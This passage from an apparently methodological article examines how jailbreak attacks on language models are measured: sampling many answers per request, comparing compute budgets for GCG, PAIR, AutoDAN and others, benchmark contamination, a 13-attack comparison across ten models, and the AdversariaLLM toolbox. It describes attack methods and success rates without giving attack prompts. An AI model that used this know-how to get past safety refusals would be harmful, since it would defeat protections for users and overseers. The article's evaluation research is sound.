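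Suppose a prompt gets a harmful answer 2% of the time. A test with one answer would almost certainly record a failure. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent answers is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

An attacker who can ask 100 times will therefore probably succeed. So will somebody among 100 users who each send the prompt once.

Two models with the same average ASR with one answer per request can have very different ASRs with 100. If every request has a 2% chance of success per answer, the expected ASR with 100 answers is 87%. If half the requests have a 4% chance and the other half have none, the average for a single answer is still 2%, but the expected ASR with 100 answers is only about 49%.

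Beyer and colleagues found that changing the number of answers sampled per request can reverse the order of two models. With GCG's usual loss and 250 steps, the attack success rate with one answer was 20% on Gemma 3 1B and 37% on Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 answers, it was 87% on Gemma and 79% on Llama. Gemma was less likely to give a harmful answer on a single try, but over 50 tries it gave at least one for more of the requests. A leaderboard's designers would have to choose a number of answers before they could rank the two models by robustness.

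Repeating a request can work without any attack. When Beyer and colleagues put the requests to Llama 3.1 8B, they measured an ASR of 46% with 50 answers and 65% with 1,000. Some of these successes may be false, because StrongREJECT has more chances to make a mistake when it judges more answers. Testers who draw many answers therefore need a more accurate judge.

Turning off random sampling doesn't guarantee identical answers either. Researchers often save time by having a model answer several prompts at once, but this can change the answers when the prompts differ in length. Beyer, Schwinn and others also built *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for jailbreak tests that reduces this problem. With the usual software, Llama 3.1 8B's 256-token answers matched those it gave to the same prompts alone only 19% of the time. The toolbox raised this to 71%. Results can still vary between computers,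 and some models' prompts automatically include the current date.

### A common budget

AutoAttack uses the same number of steps and queries on every network. Jailbreak researchers can't just copy this, because a "step" means something different in each attack. Beyer and colleagues compared the computation needed for one step with that needed for one more answer of 256 tokens:

| Attack | Answers that cost as much as one step |
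|---|---|
| PAIR | 35 |
| BEAST | 45 |
| GCG | 92 |
| AutoDAN | 322 |
| GCG guided by a judge | 392 |

GCG and BEAST are both attacks that search for a suffix. At its usual settings, GCG uses less than 0.01% of its computation on the single answer that decides whether it succeeded. Beyer and colleagues tried stopping the search earlier and drawing more answers. The attacks could then match their original results with up to 100 times less computation, or raise the attack success rate by up to 37 percentage points with the same amount. Matching the original results with the least computation took 100 to 200 answers, and it made little difference whether the attacks drew them all at the end or throughout the search.

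The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, and the best split between searching and sampling may differ for larger models. Still, a standard test that ran GCG at its usual settings would waste most of its compute.

The budget also matters more than it does for images, because it has to partly replace ε as the limit on the attacker. *AdversariaLLM* records an attack's effort as queries, time and arithmetic operations, and counts the effort of finding a prompt separately from that of sampling answers. Researchers need more than one measure because attackers have different constraints. Someone attacking a commercial service may lose access after too many queries, while someone with a copy of the model worries only about computing time. GCG could take little effort by one attacker's measure and a lot by the other's.

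### A target that stays the same

RobustBench's Model Zoo lets anyone download the exact network behind a result. Companies may change a closed language model or the filters around it without telling anyone, so a researcher who gets a different attack success rate a month later can't tell whether the first test was wrong. Schwinn and colleagues left closed models out of their study for this reason. They had also found that companies often suspended accounts that submitted harmful requests for judging.

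Stored open models avoid the problem, but few people use the same open model for years, and developers can train its successors on a public test. Xu and colleagues simulated this by training two older models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, on HarmBench. The average ASR across 13 attacks fell from 60% to 32%. *SoK* also reports a drop of 26 points on new requests, which would mean that the training generalized beyond HarmBench. But the 13 results for the trained Qwen model on the new requests are identical to those for the trained Mistral model on HarmBench. This looks like a copying error, so the 26-point figure isn't reliable.

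The two newer closed models in that comparison, OpenAI's o1-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an average attack success rate of 20% on HarmBench. Xu and colleagues conclude that familiarity with the benchmark explains only part of the newer models' robustness. That is plausible, but familiarity may explain a large part, and outsiders don't know what either company used for training.

### Thirteen attacks on ten models

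The survey's main experiment used the same 13 attacks on ten models, with 200 HarmBench requests. GPT-4o judged the answers, a second judge checked them, and people settled disagreements. The table shows eight of the attacks. To measure transfer, Xu and colleagues prepared prompts on four of the models and replayed them on three others. They counted tokens on Llama 3 8B.

| Attack | Average ASR | Lowest and highest ASR | ASR after transfer | Tokens per request |
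|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 66.6% | 0%, 91% | 32.3% | 5,682 |
| ActorBreaker | 61.4% | 25%, 79.5% | 30.6% | 81,789 |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack | 57.7% | 0%, 99% | 43.4% | 444,005 |
| CodeAttacker | 54.6% | 28%, 80% | 18.0% | 889 |
| GPTFuzzer | 52.2% | 1%, 92.5% | 7.8% | 15,959 |
| PAIR | 50.2% | 14%, 80% | 28.4% | 74,162 |
| PAP | 48.6% | 10%, 75% | 35.8% | 13,790 |
| Best-of-N | 18.1% | 3.5%, 42.5% | 4.1% | 28,781 |

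The attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues succeeded on at least 91% of the requests for six of the models and on at most 5% for the other four. They had customized it for each model, but a fixed comparison doesn't allow that. Its 0% success rates on o1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 Max therefore don't show that a customized version would fail.

No attack was best against every model, which again favors an ensemble. The 13 attacks succeeded 23.2% of the time on average against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but ReNeLLM, which hides a request inside another task, succeeded 79.5% of the time. Against o1-mini, the average success rate was 16.8% and the highest was 68.5%. Xu and colleagues describe the robustness of these two models as a "qualitative leap", which fits the average success rates much better than the highest ones.

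Attacks with similar ASR can also differ in the number of tokens they use, which a ranking by ASR alone does not show. CodeAttacker, which puts the request into a fixed programming template, used 889 tokens per request. Another attack used 444,005, about 500 times as many, and had nearly the same average ASR.

Transfer was generally poor. Even the best attack succeeded on only 43.4% of the replayed requests, although the three new targets were fairly small open models. The survey also divides each attack's ASR on the new target by its ASR on the original model. DrAttack had the highest average ratio, 2.62, but succeeded on only 11.4% of the requests after transfer. A low original ASR can produce a large ratio, and DrAttack's ASR on one of the original models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was only 2.5%.

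The survey's measure of stability has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues wrote ten prompts for each of 12 requests and calculated how much the results varied. The variation is zero whether all ten prompts succeed or all ten fail, so a useless attack would seem perfectly stable. The high figures for ReNeLLM do show that, for each of the 12 requests, some of its prompts worked and others failed, so the result of a test with a single prompt would depend heavily on luck.

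Best-of-N's measured success can vary widely when the budget and judge aren't fixed. Its ASR on Llama 3 8B was 11% in the survey and 100% in Limbach and colleagues' comparison. The survey's 28,781 tokens per request are too few for the 10,000 tries in the original version of the attack, whereas Limbach and colleagues allowed 512 answers and counted any that StrongREJECT scored above 0.5 as a success. The two tests also used different requests. Best-of-N's successes shrank more than any other attack's when Schwinn and colleagues corrected for false positives, so the 100% may be far too high, while the survey's small budget may have made the 11% too low. AutoAttack's users don't face disagreements this large about an ordinary classifier.

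### Standardizing everything except the attack

Rando and colleagues conclude that security problems are less clearly defined for language models than for images, and harder to solve and evaluate. After a decade of work, researchers still haven't solved the problem of tiny changes to images, even though it is simple and precisely defined. They warn that another decade of research could produce just as little.

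The paper also considers the opposite view, that researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones and that newer models are harder to break. It accepts that models may have improved against typical attacks, but sees hardly any progress in the worst case. The survey's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1-mini are consistent with both points.

Their claim that the best attacks often come from people and can't be found by optimization now seems too pessimistic. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, people succeeded in more scenarios than the automated search, but that search still broke most of the defenses it was tried on. Weak gradients are therefore less of an obstacle to a standard attack than they seemed in early 2025. The problems with judges and budgets remain, and stronger attacks make the judge problem worse if they learn to exploit a judge's mistakes.

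Rando and colleagues recommend that papers state whether they aim to expose a real danger or to advance scientific understanding. To expose a danger, showing that an attack works can be valuable even without a precise measure of harm. To advance understanding, researchers should choose a narrow problem that they can define and measure exactly. A standard jailbreak attack mostly serves scientific understanding, but readers will be tempted to treat its results as evidence about real danger.

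*AdversariaLLM* provides tested versions of 12 attacks and 13 judges, but doesn't prescribe an attack. It stores the settings and the exact tokens the model received, and warns researchers when they use a judge differently than the paper that introduced it did.

Such details can change the results considerably. As with the attacks from Claudini, a suffix that GCG finds may turn into different tokens when someone types it as text. Earlier programs checked the suffix on its own and missed changes where it meets the rest of the prompt. In 3,000 runs of GCG, the toolbox's stricter check rejected 2% more candidate prompts than existing programs did and affected 94% of the runs. With the same attack, model and requests, this and other corrections to token handling raised the ASR by up to 28% on some models, so a software error could make a model look more robust than it is.

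The check also confirms that an attacker could have submitted the text, as subtracting one picture from another does for images. Researchers can standardize the check without agreeing on what attackers should write.

*AdversariaLLM* mainly supports open models and can't yet test defenses added around a model, such as SmoothLLM. Much of the evidence about judges, sampling and software errors comes from overlapping teams at the Technical University of Munich, where Limbach and colleagues developed IHO, so independent replications would be useful. Two researchers who use the toolbox can still choose different attacks and budgets and report very different attack success rates (ASRs) for the same defense. But its records would show whether a "2% ASR" came from one answer per request or from 100, and another researcher could rerun the test with a larger budget.
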